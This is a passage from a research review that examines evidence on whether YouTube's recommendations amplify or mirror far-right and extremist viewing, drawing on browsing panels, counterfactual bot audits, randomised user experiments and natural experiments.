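| Anti-woke | 39% | 12% | 7% | 36% | 6% |
| Right | 38% | 7% | 9% | 40% | 6% |
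| Far right | 36% | 8% | 6% | 41% | 9% |

Another video preceded 36% of far-right views and 40% of left-leaning ones, so the recommender doesn't seem to have been unusually important for the far right. The researchers compare arrivals from another video with all other arrivals, including those from the homepage, which also consists largely of recommendations. Including homepage arrivals raises the share of views that could have come from recommendations to 44% for the far right and 51% for the left.

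These figures are uncertain in both directions. A person who goes from one video to another may have followed a link in the description instead of a recommendation. A video that played automatically in a background tab could look like an arrival from an external website. The previous page also shows only the last step, so it misses cases where someone first found a channel through a recommendation and now reaches it through a link.

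External links suggest that many viewers already had related interests. Of the far-right and right-leaning videos that people opened straight after visiting a news site, about half followed a visit to a right-leaning or far-right site, such as Fox News or Breitbart.

For the last test, the researchers divided viewing into sessions. A session ended when someone stayed away from YouTube for more than an hour after a video, or more than ten minutes after any other YouTube page. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the beginning. Every kind of political video made up a smaller share of longer sessions.

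This is good evidence against the idea that people typically start with a moderate video and end up watching extreme ones a few hours later. It is less informative about slower changes. If recommendations altered someone's tastes over several months, far-right videos would become more common throughout their sessions, not just at the end. Homepage recommendations could also affect which video starts a session. And 80% of sessions contained only one video, so they couldn't show any change from one video to the next.

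The team did find that after people watched at least four far-right videos in one session, their daily far-right viewing rose by about 31 seconds more than that of similar people who had never watched more than one in a session. The researchers warn against concluding that the videos caused this, because a growing interest in far-right politics could explain both the initial session and the later viewing.

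### What YouTube offered and what people followed

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, used a browser extension to record what 1,181 US participants watched and what YouTube recommended to them. Participants took part for a median of 133 days between July and December 2020. The researchers oversampled heavy YouTube users and people who had expressed racial or gender resentment in a 2018 survey, then weighted the results to resemble the US adult population.

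Whenever a participant watched a video, the extension saved a copy of the page. The researchers extracted the sidebar recommendations from it and checked whether the button under the video read "Subscribe" or "Subscribed". They didn't collect homepage recommendations in this way.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues compared mainstream news channels with two groups of potentially harmful channels. The 322 "alternative" channels included Joe Rogan's and Steven Crowder's, and the 290 "extremist" channels included the white supremacist David Duke's. In their 2022 preprint, the researchers note that both groups are predominantly right-wing, so the results can't show whether YouTube treats left and right differently.

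About 15% of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6% watched at least one extremist video, compared with 44% for mainstream news. Only 0.6% of participants, equivalent to about seven people in a sample this size, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The study is therefore much better at showing how rare heavy extremist viewing was than at explaining how people came to it.

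Hostile sexism, measured in the 2018 survey, strongly predicted who watched alternative videos. The researchers' model predicts 0.4 minutes of viewing a week for people with the lowest score and 383 minutes for those with the highest, although the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 1,933.

People who subscribed to the channel they were watching accounted for 61% of views of alternative channels and 55% of views of extremist channels. Including people who subscribed to another channel of the same type raises these shares to 93% and 85%. External websites and search engines led to about half of the views of each type, compared with 42% for mainstream news. Visits to social networks popular with the far right, such as Gab, preceded 9% of views of extremist channels.

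The extension recorded the sidebar, so Chen and colleagues could compare the recommendations YouTube showed with the ones people followed. Next to extremist videos, 54% of all recommendations led to alternative or extremist channels, as did 74% of the recommendations people followed. Next to alternative videos, the figures were 50% and 54%. Viewers of extremist videos therefore seem to have preferred this material to the other suggestions, although YouTube may also have placed it nearer the top of the list, where people are more likely to click.

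### Counting rabbit holes

People use "rabbit hole" loosely, so Chen and colleagues defined it with four conditions. They applied the conditions in turn and counted how many video visits still qualified after each one.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It took them to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
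| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only about one visit in 10,000 met all four conditions. For extremist channels alone, the rate was one in 50,000, and those visits came from 1% of participants. Chen and colleagues concluded that YouTube's algorithms were not sending people down rabbit holes in late 2020, perhaps because the company had changed the recommender in 2019.

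The paper presents its counts as lower bounds, and the 0.01% may well be too low. It covers about 1.1 million views and 8.3 million recommendations. At the reported average of roughly 18 recommendations per video, those recommendations came from about 460,000 views, so sidebar data seems to be missing for more than half of the views. Even a figure several times higher would be a tiny share of viewing. But 3% of US adults is several million people, and one click can matter if the person then becomes a regular viewer.

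The researchers also say that non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for these channels. This is true of a typical non-subscriber's sidebar, but non-subscribers were so numerous that together they received 47% of the recommendations for alternative channels and 55% of those for extremist channels.

Non-subscribers also made 51% of the clicks on recommendations for extremist videos, but only 15% of the views of those videos. Their views were therefore five or six times as likely as subscribers' views to have come from a recorded recommendation. Some of these people may have been subscribers, because the extension could detect a subscription only when someone watched the channel. Still, recommendations seem to have mattered more for occasional viewers than for the committed audience that did most of the watching.

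In *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem*, Ballard (2023) draws a less reassuring conclusion from the same study, that YouTube may have stopped promoting harmful videos to mainstream viewers but now promotes them "precisely to the people who are most likely to believe" them. This argument is mainly about harm, which a recommender could cause even if it mirrored preferences perfectly. But it also bears on amplification, because the study leaves open whether subscribers would have watched as much without the recommendations.

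### An explanation based on supply and demand

The main alternative to the amplification account is that far-right viewing grew because creators supplied videos people already wanted, not because recommendations changed the minds of moderates. Munger and Phillips (2022) argue in *Right-Wing YouTube* that an audience for far-right videos already existed but had little to watch. YouTube made such videos easy to produce and fund, because one person can stream an hour of commentary in an hour and devoted fans can donate to the channel.

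Munger and Phillips tracked 35 right-wing channels. Views of alt-lite and alt-right videos rose until mid-2017 and then fell steeply, even though these channels were uploading more, while views of more mainstream conservative channels grew or levelled off. The researchers suggest that many people had watched far-right channels only because they were the closest available match to what they wanted, and left when more conservative creators joined YouTube. The decline began well before YouTube started demoting far-right videos in January 2019, so the demotion can't have caused it.

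Horta Ribeiro (2019), responding to an early version of the paper in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, objected that its account can't explain why commenters moved from milder channels to the alt-right. The account can explain part of this movement, because people may switch when a channel that suits them better appears. It has more trouble explaining why people would keep moving to alt-right channels long after those channels had become easy to find.

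Horta Ribeiro also suspected that the decline reflected missing data, since YouTube had banned the alt-right channels that ranked first, third and fifth by views. When Munger and Phillips rechecked the videos in their original dataset in May 2020, 90% of the alt-right ones were still online, compared with 99% of the conservative ones. But this check couldn't include channels that had disappeared before they first collected data.

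The panel described above also gives some reason to doubt that far-right viewing fell. Hosseinmardi and colleagues recorded views as they happened, estimated the politics of videos that later disappeared, and found that far-right videos' share of watch time rose between 2016 and 2019. The two studies could both be right, because they used different channels and the panel covers only Americans.

Munger and Phillips say their trends are consistent with recommendations playing a large role, and that earlier changes to the recommender could have reduced far-right viewing.

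Munger and Phillips's account is also compatible with amplification, because it includes efficient matching of viewers and videos, and recommendations do much of that matching. Suppose 100 people would enjoy a fringe channel, but only 20 would find it on their own. If recommendations bring the audience to 80, the channel has four times as many viewers, though nobody's tastes have changed. If Munger and Phillips are right, YouTube could still have greatly increased the viewing of far-right videos, even if it did not create the demand for them.

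### Whether creators lead or follow

*The YouTube Apparatus* (Munger, 2024) later gave the audience a more active role. Creators constantly see how many views, likes and comments their videos get, and they adapt. Munger argues that demand therefore "creates its own supply", and that creators and audiences radicalise each other. In an extreme example, people used automation to make huge numbers of children's videos from familiar characters and popular keywords because toddlers kept watching them.

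The direction of influence matters for policy. In a project description for SSRC's *Social Data Research Fellowship*, Munger argues that if ideologues make most extremist videos, YouTube should demote or ban them, but if the creators mainly want money, YouTube should stop paying for such videos.

How creators respond to view counts also matters for separating mirroring from amplification, because those counts include views that came from recommendations. If YouTube boosts angry videos, creators may make more of them, and the extra viewing will then look like evidence of audience demand.

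In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) tried to measure whether video producers lead viewers or follow them. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support groups that break the law or use violence for a cause. They also obtained the participants' YouTube histories for that year. After excluding people with few recorded videos, they compared 52 people who had become substantially more extreme with 286 who had not changed much.

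The more extreme group watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language. But over the year, both kinds of language became less common in the videos this group watched. This doesn't fit a simple account of people becoming more extreme by watching ever angrier videos.

The researchers then used Granger tests, which check whether one series of measurements helps to predict another. To test whether creators lead viewers, they fitted a model of the form

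language watched today = constant + (weighted sum of language watched on previous days) + (weighted sum of language in new videos on previous days)

If adding the last term clearly improves the prediction, changes in production tend to come before changes in consumption. Swapping the two series tests the opposite direction.

In the more extreme group, production predicted consumption for three of six kinds of language: anger, power and references to out-groups. Consumption predicted production only for anger. In the unchanged group, production did not predict consumption for any of the six, but consumption predicted production for negativity and references to out-groups. Chandio and Nithyanand conclude that in the more extreme group, creators mostly lead their audiences and anger forms a feedback loop.

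This is weak evidence about influence, and the researchers say their tests do not establish causality. They ran 24 tests and reported the time lag that gave the strongest result for each, so a few of the six positive findings could be due to chance. News events could also explain the order. When Russia invaded Ukraine, channels may have covered it immediately while some people watched a few days later. The 52 viewers can't have influenced channels as large as Fox News and CNN, so at best their habits represent those of a much wider audience. The study has no record of recommendations, so it can't show whether people found angrier videos through YouTube's suggestions or through their own searches and subscriptions.

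### Preferences that recommendations may have shaped

In all these studies, participants had often used YouTube for years before recording began. Suppose someone clicked on a recommendation for an unfamiliar channel in 2017, subscribed, and then watched two of its videos a week. Over 19 weeks in 2020, the extension would record 38 views by a subscriber. None would count under the rabbit-hole rule, because the click that started the habit happened three years earlier.

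Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. People who were likely to follow such recommendations may already have subscribed before 2019, leaving few new cases to find. Although the 2018 survey came before the recorded viewing, participants had already been using YouTube for years, so earlier recommendations may even have increased the resentment it measured.

Visits from external links can also result from earlier recommendations. A person who posts a link on Facebook may have found the video in their YouTube sidebar, but everyone who follows the link will appear to have arrived independently of the recommender.

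But a habit that began with a recommendation might have formed without it. The subscriber in the example might have found the same channel a month later through a friend. To measure the effect of the recommendation, researchers would need to know what that person would have watched without it. This is why Hosseinmardi's team later used real viewing histories to build counterfactual bots.

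## Experiments that separate the viewer's choice from the recommendation

Researchers can separate a viewer's choices from YouTube's recommendations by giving several accounts the same viewing history and then changing how each account picks its next video. YouTube has the same viewing data on every account at that point, so if their later viewing differs by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from how they chose.

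Researchers have used both bots and real people to separate the viewer's choice from the recommendation. A related kind of experiment changes the recommendations and leaves people free to choose.

### Copying a viewer, then following the recommendations

Hosseinmardi and colleagues based their counterfactual bots on a panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. From the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they took 24,871 histories, each a run of 120 consecutive videos. They gave each video its channel's partisan score, taken from an earlier project that drew on Reddit communities. Negative scores indicate a left leaning and positive scores a right leaning. The scores average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and videos more than two standard deviations above average count as far right.

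The team selected 125 histories. Of these, 32 were almost entirely centrist, and 93 came from a far-right group that the team divided into low, medium and high consumption. Only about 1% of all histories fell into the far-right group, so a random sample of 125 would have contained one or two. The paper calls the 125 histories "focal users", but the whole far-right group came from 90 people, so some of the 93 histories must have come from the same person.

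For each history, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos in the same order. The researchers call this the learning phase. Each bot then watched 60 more videos under its own rule:

- The *control* bot continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
- The *up next* bot always played the first video in the sidebar.
- The *random sidebar* bot picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
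- The *random homepage* bot picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The team repeated this two or three times for most histories to allow for random variation. The bots played each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, which compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

The main measure is the gap between the control bot and a bot that follows a rule:

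preference = (partisan score of the control bot's videos) − (partisan score of the rule-following bot's videos)

If the control bot's videos average 0.20 and the up-next bot's average 0.12, the preference is 0.08. A positive number means the person went further to the right than the recommendations alone would have taken them.

The gap was small for centrists. It grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history, and for the heaviest far-right viewers, all three rule-following bots watched clearly more moderate videos than the person had. The results for far-left viewers were similar. For the 17 heaviest far-right histories, subscribing the bots to each person's three most visited channels made little difference.

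The researchers then estimated how the gap depends on a viewer's history:

preference at step *t* = α + β₁ × *t* + β₂ × (centre videos) + β₃ × (right videos) + β₄ × (far-right videos)

The three counts come from the learning phase.

| Rule | α | α as a share of one standard deviation | Change in the gap for each far-right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 36% | +0.003 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 20% | +0.003 |
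| Random homepage | 0.047 | 59% | +0.002 |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues interpret the positive values of α as confirming that recommendations moderate what people watch, most strongly on the homepage. But in the equation as printed, α is the predicted gap at step zero for someone whose first 60 videos included no centre, right or far-right videos, rather than the average gap, and few people have such a history. For the up next bot, each centre video lowers the gap by about 0.001, so 40 of them would cancel α, while 20 far-right videos would add 0.06 to the gap. The comparison between groups of viewers is therefore better evidence of moderation than the three values of α.

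The estimate of β₁ rounds to zero, so the team concludes that the bots' paths did not become more or less extreme as they went on. Rounding to three decimals leaves some room for doubt, because a change of 0.0004 per video would round to zero but add up to 0.024 over 60 videos, almost as much as α for up next.

### What the gap can and cannot show

The team chose its far-right viewers using only the first 60 of the 120 videos in each history, so what people watched in the second half did not affect the selection. Selecting people for watching many far-right videos across all 120 could have built the result into the experiment. The control bots would have been certain to watch many such videos in the second half, and bots following almost any other rule would have looked moderate by comparison. Any remaining bias probably works against the finding, because some people will have been selected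 during an unusually far-right spell and then returned to their normal habits, which would make the control bots' later viewing more moderate.

A more serious problem is that the real people were using YouTube's recommendations when they produced these histories. The control bot therefore copies a mixture of the person's own preferences and what YouTube had offered them. Suppose a person's viewing averages 0.15 and the up next bot's averages 0.10, giving a measured preference of 0.05. Without recommendations, the person might have averaged 0.05, which would mean YouTube moved their viewing to the right, or 0.20, which would mean YouTube moved it to the left. The experiment would report the same preference of 0.05 in both cases.

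In their abstract, Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe the missing comparison as what a user would have viewed without recommendations. Their bots instead show what the user would have viewed by following only recommendations. The researchers acknowledge that preferences and platform design influence each other in a "complex feedback loop", and that recommendations shape users' experiences to some degree. But in their formula, they still attribute the whole gap to preference.

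People also choose which recommendations to click. Suppose a sidebar of 20 videos contains four from the far right. A bot that picks at random will play one of them a fifth of the time, while someone looking for such videos may choose one every time. The same sidebar would moderate the bot's viewing but keep supplying the person with far-right videos. Chen and colleagues found signs of this selective clicking among real viewers, who followed recommendations to alternative and extremist channels more often than those channels' share of the sidebar would predict. The amplification-paradox simulation described earlier also showed that random and selective clicking can lead to different results.

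The team removed viewer choice to isolate what the recommender does by itself. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024) quotes the study's co-author Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who said that someone who randomly followed the algorithm would probably watch less radical content than they typically do. That is a fair summary of the experiment, but the article's title is a stronger claim, because few people use YouTube that way. The bots come closest to a viewer who leaves autoplay running. For such viewers, the study is good evidence against the idea that the system leads them to more extreme content than they would choose themselves.

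The finding also depends on the benchmark. Far-right videos may make up a smaller share of the recommendations than of what a far-right viewer usually watches, but still a much larger share than of the videos available. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did not compare the recommendations with the videos available.

Several features of the set-up may have made the recommendations look more moderate than the ones real people saw. The bots had no searches, no years of earlier viewing and no record of visits to other websites. Chouaki and colleagues point out that such visits can affect recommendations through Google's trackers. With less information about a person's politics, YouTube may have recommended more popular, general videos. The bots also ran in early 2023, while the histories came from 2021 and 2022, a period that included the US midterm elections. The control bots were replaying old videos,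 while the other bots chose from YouTube's 2023 recommendations. The researchers add that the results apply only to desktop viewing and to the period after YouTube's changes of 2019.

### How quickly old viewing stops mattering

In a second experiment, the same team measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. Each bot copied one of 44 medium or heavy far-right histories for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist's history. The "forgetting time" is the number of videos a bot watches after the switch before its recommendations look like those of a viewer who had never watched far-right videos.

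After the bot switched away from far-right videos, the sidebar took about 30 videos to adjust, and this number was almost the same whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos beforehand. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history. It still showed a small share of far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

The sidebar's suggestions depend partly on the video being watched, which is probably a large part of why they change so quickly. A bot playing a centrist video will see suggestions related to that video whatever it watched last week. The experiment therefore shows that someone who has already changed their habits won't keep seeing far-right suggestions in the sidebar for long. It is less reassuring about someone who is trying to change, because that person opens YouTube on the homepage, where the old suggestions last longest, and has to pass them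 over 30 or more times. The bots followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment can't measure how often a person would click on those suggestions instead.

For bots that kept watching far-right videos, the sidebar stayed almost as partisan as before, so YouTube had not generally withdrawn far-right suggestions. The shift toward moderate videos in the first experiment appeared when the bots began to watch whatever YouTube recommended, and it probably built up over several steps. A slightly more moderate video leads to a slightly more moderate sidebar, which makes the next video more moderate again.

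The bots also help explain why, in the earlier panel study, people who watched a burst of far-right videos went on to watch more of them. If YouTube had responded to the burst by recommending too many similar videos, bots that followed recommendations after a burst should have moved to the right along with the person, and the gap between them should have shrunk. Instead, the gap generally grew as the number of far-right videos among the last six rose from two to four. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that bursts signal a change in the person's tastes. This is plausible, but the problem with the control bot applies here too. A person who had just developed an interest in the far right may have picked the far-right suggestions from a mostly moderate list, in which case what they watched depended on both their new taste and the recommendations.

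### Bots that choose selectively

*YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (Habib and Nithyanand, 2025) partly answers the objection that people don't click blindly by giving its bots preferences. The study concerns emotional language, not politics. Each of 560 logged-in accounts started from a video about news, fitness or gaming, or from one chosen at random. At each of 100 steps, the bot scored the transcripts of the 20 up-next videos and chose the one that best matched its assigned preference. Five of the preferences were for anger, grievance, language about "us" and "them", negativity and positivity. A sixth, deliberately meaningless, was for transcripts with a high proportion of the letter "h". Control bots chose at random.

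Bots that preferred anger received recommendations that were 138% angrier than the control bots' when they started from news, and 271% angrier when they started from fitness. A preference for the letter "h" produced much smaller increases, most of which could have been chance. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of YouTube's personalisation, because an anger-seeking bot is usually watching an angry video, and YouTube would probably recommend more angry videos beside it to any viewer.

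For each chosen video, the researchers collected personalised suggestions from the bot's own account and contextual suggestions from a visitor who was not signed in, to find out how much the account's history added. They expected the personalised suggestions to match the bot's preference more closely, but across five emotional preferences and four kinds of starting video, these matched less well in 14 of the 20 comparisons and better in only two, with no clear difference in the other four. For anger, the personalised suggestions scored between 6% and 9% lower.

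The researchers also collected suggestions shown beside a fixed set of videos, the same for every bot and unrelated to its preference. Here the bots' history had the opposite effect. Beside news videos, anger-seeking bots got suggestions 14% angrier than the control bots did, and for "us and them" language the increase was 10% to 15% across the three kinds of video reported.

A simple blend of the current video and the account's history could produce both results. The bot always picks the best match out of 20, so the video it is watching is often angrier than its history as a whole. Adding the history would therefore make recommendations less angry when the current video is angry, and angrier when it is neutral. Habib and Nithyanand suggest another explanation, that personalisation may also serve goals such as variety.

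Because the contextual suggestions reflect other people's viewing, Habib and Nithyanand conclude that the collective behaviour of YouTube's users causes much of the reinforcement. If the same holds for politics, a viewer who chooses one-sided videos could get a very one-sided sidebar even if their own profile has little influence, because the audiences of those videos tend to watch more of the same. Under the co-viewing benchmark, this would count as mirroring, even though the viewer's recommendations would become steadily narrower.

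The bots added videos to their watch history through an unofficial interface, without playing them as a person would, so YouTube had no normal record of watch time. This could have weakened the personalisation. Real viewers who like angry videos also do not choose the angriest one every time, so the large increases describe an extreme case. The paper also contains placeholders where some numbers should be.

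### Real users who click freely or by rule

Bots lack most of the data YouTube has about a real person. To avoid this problem, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,639 American YouTube users in late 2020 for *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. Participants were logged in to their own accounts, and each started from one of 24 videos, balanced between left and right and between political and non-political subjects. A browser extension recorded what YouTube recommended at every step.

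The team randomly assigned participants to a "preference" condition, in which they clicked whichever recommendation interested them most, or an "audit" condition, in which they followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in their past viewing, so this is the same comparison as the counterfactual bot study, but with real accounts.

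Brown and colleagues tested for three patterns that people often confuse. An echo chamber exists if recommendations differ according to the user's party or watch history. A content rabbit hole exists if recommendations match the politics of the video the user is watching. A radicalisation pathway exists if recommendations become both narrower and more extreme over time.

Mild echo chambers appeared, but only in the preference condition, where participants chose freely. There, Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants. The difference disappeared in the audit condition. The accounts in that condition carried real histories, often years long, so those histories alone were not enough to produce a detectable difference between the parties.

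Brown and colleagues attribute the echo chambers mainly to user behaviour. The experiment supports this in that removing choice removed the difference between Republicans' and Democrats' recommendations. But choice could affect later recommendations only because YouTube responded to it. In both conditions, the politics of the current video strongly predicted the politics of the next recommendations, and the two most recent videos mattered most. A Republican who clicked on a conservative video therefore got a more conservative list. If the sidebar had not depended on what people were watching, Republicans and Democrats would have received the same lists however differently they clicked. The echo chamber required both the viewer's preference and recommendations that responded to it, so the experiment can't assign a percentage of the responsibility to each.

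The strong influence of the latest videos agrees with the short forgetting time that Hosseinmardi's team found for the sidebar. It also explains why a single session can't show much about long-term habits. The echo chamber in this experiment formed over a series of clicks in one session.

An earlier version of the study reached a different conclusion about the cause. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022), in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, wrote that the algorithm "does, in fact, push real users into mild ideological echo chambers". All 527 participants in that version followed fixed rules, as in the later audit condition. By the end of the task, the recommendations shown to liberals and conservatives differed very slightly. The later version could have blurred such a small difference by grouping independents with Democrats as "non-Republicans". A weak effect of the user's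 history on the sidebar is therefore still possible, but neither version supports a large one.

Neither version found that recommendations typically radicalise people. The 2022 team also looked for individual participants in rabbit holes, which it defined as having recommendations that were very similar to one another and more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all recommendations. According to Brookings, 14 of the 527 participants, or about 3%, met this definition. The team had no comparison group that clicked freely, so it couldn't tell whether these 14 would have fared better or worse choosing videos themselves.

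### Why recommendations moved to the right

As in the 2022 version, recommendations drifted moderately to the right for participants of every ideology, and the range of political views narrowed as they did. The drift looks like a partisan asymmetry, and participants' choices can't explain it, because participants in 2022 weren't allowed to choose.

This is consistent with the results from the counterfactual bots. A far-right viewer and a far-left viewer who move towards moderately conservative videos both become less extreme. Hosseinmardi's bots for centrist viewers stayed close to zero, but the two studies use different scales, and zero on one may lie slightly to the left or right of zero on the other.

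There are three possible explanations. *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports two that the researchers raised: YouTube may simply have more conservative content, or conservative videos may do better on engagement signals such as views, watch time and likes. The third is that the algorithm favours conservative videos for some other reason.

The supply of videos could easily produce a drift to the right. The team chose starting videos that were balanced between left and right. If the whole library leans somewhat to the right, a recommender that gradually moves away from the starting video and samples the library fairly will move to the right too. The drift would then result more from the balanced starting point than from the recommender.

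If engagement drives recommendations, whether they mirror the audience depends on the benchmark. Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning videos are equally common, but people watch the right-leaning ones for longer. A system that predicts watch time will recommend more of them to everyone, including liberals who have never shown any interest. This is amplification relative to the supply of videos, but it could be exact mirroring relative to total watch time. It may still push a liberal participant towards right-leaning videos, because it mirrors other people's behaviour.

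If the drift remained after researchers had controlled for supply and engagement, that would suggest the algorithm's own design was causing it, but nobody has shown that the drift does remain. The other audits help little, because Haroon's found a lean to the right and Ibrahim's found a lean to the left.

The measure of ideology could also contribute to the apparent conservative shift. In the 2022 version, the team trained a language model to estimate a video's politics from its title, tags and description, using the political Reddit communities where people had shared similar videos. The model scored every video, including music and gaming. If it tended to place such videos slightly to the right of centre, a session that moved from political to non-political videos would appear to become more conservative. Brown and colleagues also caution that all the data come from one convenience sample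 in late 2020, when a US presidential election dominated political news.

### Changing the recommendations and leaving people free to choose

The experiments so far hold the history fixed and vary the choice. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead varied how one-sided the recommendations were. They built a website that looks like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations. This let them measure how far recommendations change what people watch and how far that viewing changes what people think, which are two further links in the feedback loop.

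They ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in the United States. The first was about gun control and the other three were about the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. The team randomly assigned each person to one of two recommendation systems. After each video, the balanced system offered two videos on the same side as the one just watched and two on the other side, while the slanted system offered three and one.

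Participants whose earlier answers placed them in the most liberal or most conservative third started with a video from their own side. The team randomly assigned the middle third, whom it calls moderates, to a liberal or conservative starting video.

The slanted system raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it for conservatives by 12. People choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points. Three in four of the slanted system's recommendations matched the slant of the last video watched, compared with two in four under the balanced system. The random shift is smaller than that 25-point difference because a conservative pick after a liberal video makes the next list mostly conservative. After a liberal starting video, a random chooser's chance of picking a liberal one is 75% at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, 56% at the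 third and 53% at the fourth. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced system.

Under both systems, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than random choice would predict. In this setting, a moderate change in the list therefore affected viewing at least as much as participants' political tastes did.

That comparison probably overstates the influence of recommendations on YouTube itself. Participants could choose only from the four videos shown, whereas a YouTube user can search, open a subscription or leave. In a separate test, people could guess a video's political side from its thumbnail, channel and view count better than chance, but liberal videos about gun control were particularly hard to identify. People can't choose by their politics if they don't know which side a video is on. Regular YouTube viewers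 know many of the channels, so their preferences should have more effect there.

Even so, the experiment shows that recommendations affected what people watched, which viewing records could not establish. The team assigned the systems at random, so the two groups had the same preferences on average, and the difference in what they watched must have come from the recommendations. If YouTube gave one political side more places in the sidebar than its audience's behaviour justified, the extra exposure would very likely lead to some extra viewing, which would then appear in the co-viewing data.

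The effect on opinions was much weaker. Liu and colleagues measured policy views on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In most comparisons they detected no difference between people who had used the slanted system and people who had used the balanced one. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, where the slanted system made conservatives more conservative on the minimum wage by 0.03 and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video to the right by 0.05. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so larger ones were unlikely to go unnoticed. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question.

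The starting video had more influence than the recommendation system. Among moderates who used the slanted system, those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. Under the balanced system, there was no clear difference. This may mean that a single video matters more when the recommendations that follow continue in the same direction. But the experiments were designed to test each effect separately, and a clear result in one group and an unclear result in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

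The slant also affected how long some moderates watched. In the third experiment, those who started with a liberal video watched for about seven minutes longer under the slanted system. In the first, those who started with a conservative video watched for about five minutes less. These are large changes for sessions that lasted 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that the "moderates" in their samples leaned somewhat liberal and disliked being offered mostly conservative videos. A system trained to increase watch time would learn from such reactions to give people more of what they already agree with, without anyone designing it to.

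The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole idea. Participants watched a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, with no choice of what came next. The increasing series had no detectable effect on opinions compared with the constant one. The team had to construct these series by hand because the real recommendations it had collected did not become more extreme. On average, the videos recommended after an extreme one were slightly more moderate, which agrees with the counterfactual bot results.

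Liu and colleagues collected recommendations without any watch history, so their lists were less personalized than a real user's. They studied two issues on which many Americans already have firm opinions. They could not have detected strong effects in a very small group of susceptible people. They compared a slanted recommender with a balanced one, rather than with no recommendations at all. They measured opinions immediately after one session, so the experiments could not capture changes that take months.

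## Natural experiments and data held by the platform

Outside researchers can't switch YouTube's recommendations on and off. But they can sometimes use a natural experiment, an event that changes how many people see a recommendation without changing how many people want to watch the recommended video.

Suppose a popular website links to one of channel A's videos, and 50,000 extra people open it in a day. YouTube recommends a video from channel B beside it. If nothing else has made people more interested in B, the extra clicks on B's video probably come from people who would not have watched it without the recommendation. This reasoning would fail if the surge followed a televised debate between the owners of A and B, because the debate would have sent people looking for both.

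### A surge of shoppers on Amazon

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, used this idea to study Amazon. Someone shopping for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat but might have searched for one anyway. They call such a click a convenience click, whereas a causal click comes from someone who would not otherwise have reached the product.

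They used the browsing records of 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing toolbar, covering 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014. Amazon's web addresses included a code for the type of link a person had followed, so the team could separate recommendation clicks from direct visits, such as those from a search.

The team looked for days when a product received at least five times its usual traffic and five times the previous day's. It kept a surge only if direct visits to the recommended products had stayed fairly steady, varying over the week by no more than 30% of the size of the surge. This left about 4,300 surges. For each one, the team calculated

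causal click rate = (extra recommendation clicks) ÷ (extra visits to the product)

In an invented example, a product normally gets 100 visits a day, which lead to 12 recommendation clicks. A surge adds 400 visits and another 12 clicks, so the causal click rate is 3%. At that rate, a normal day's 100 visits would produce three causal clicks, and the other nine would be convenience clicks. The method works because people who already wanted the recommended product are part of the normal traffic, and their number should not change during the surge.

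The actual results were similar. The causal click rate was about 3%, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that at least 75% of recommendation clicks on these products would probably have happened anyway. Recommendations accounted for about 30% of all product page visits, so if the same proportion held across the site, they caused only about 8% of those visits. The researchers note that this is close to the result of a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations increased page views per user by 5% to 9%.

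### Whether the method works for political videos

The Amazon estimate assumes that steady direct visits mean steady interest. But a visitor who becomes interested in the recommended product during the surge can click the recommendation, so the new interest may not appear as a direct visit. This would overstate the influence of recommendations, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion that at least 75% of the clicks would have happened anyway.

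A more serious problem would arise if surge visitors were less open to recommendations than ordinary visitors. People who follow a link to a cheap e-book may buy it and leave, which would make the causal click rate too low and the 75% too high. Sharma and colleagues found that deal websites accounted for only about 3% of visits to e-books during surges, and that removing these visits changed little. But products with surges were more popular than average, and their visitors included more people with a strong interest in that type of product. Requiring steady direct visits also tended to select products whose recommendations few people wanted.

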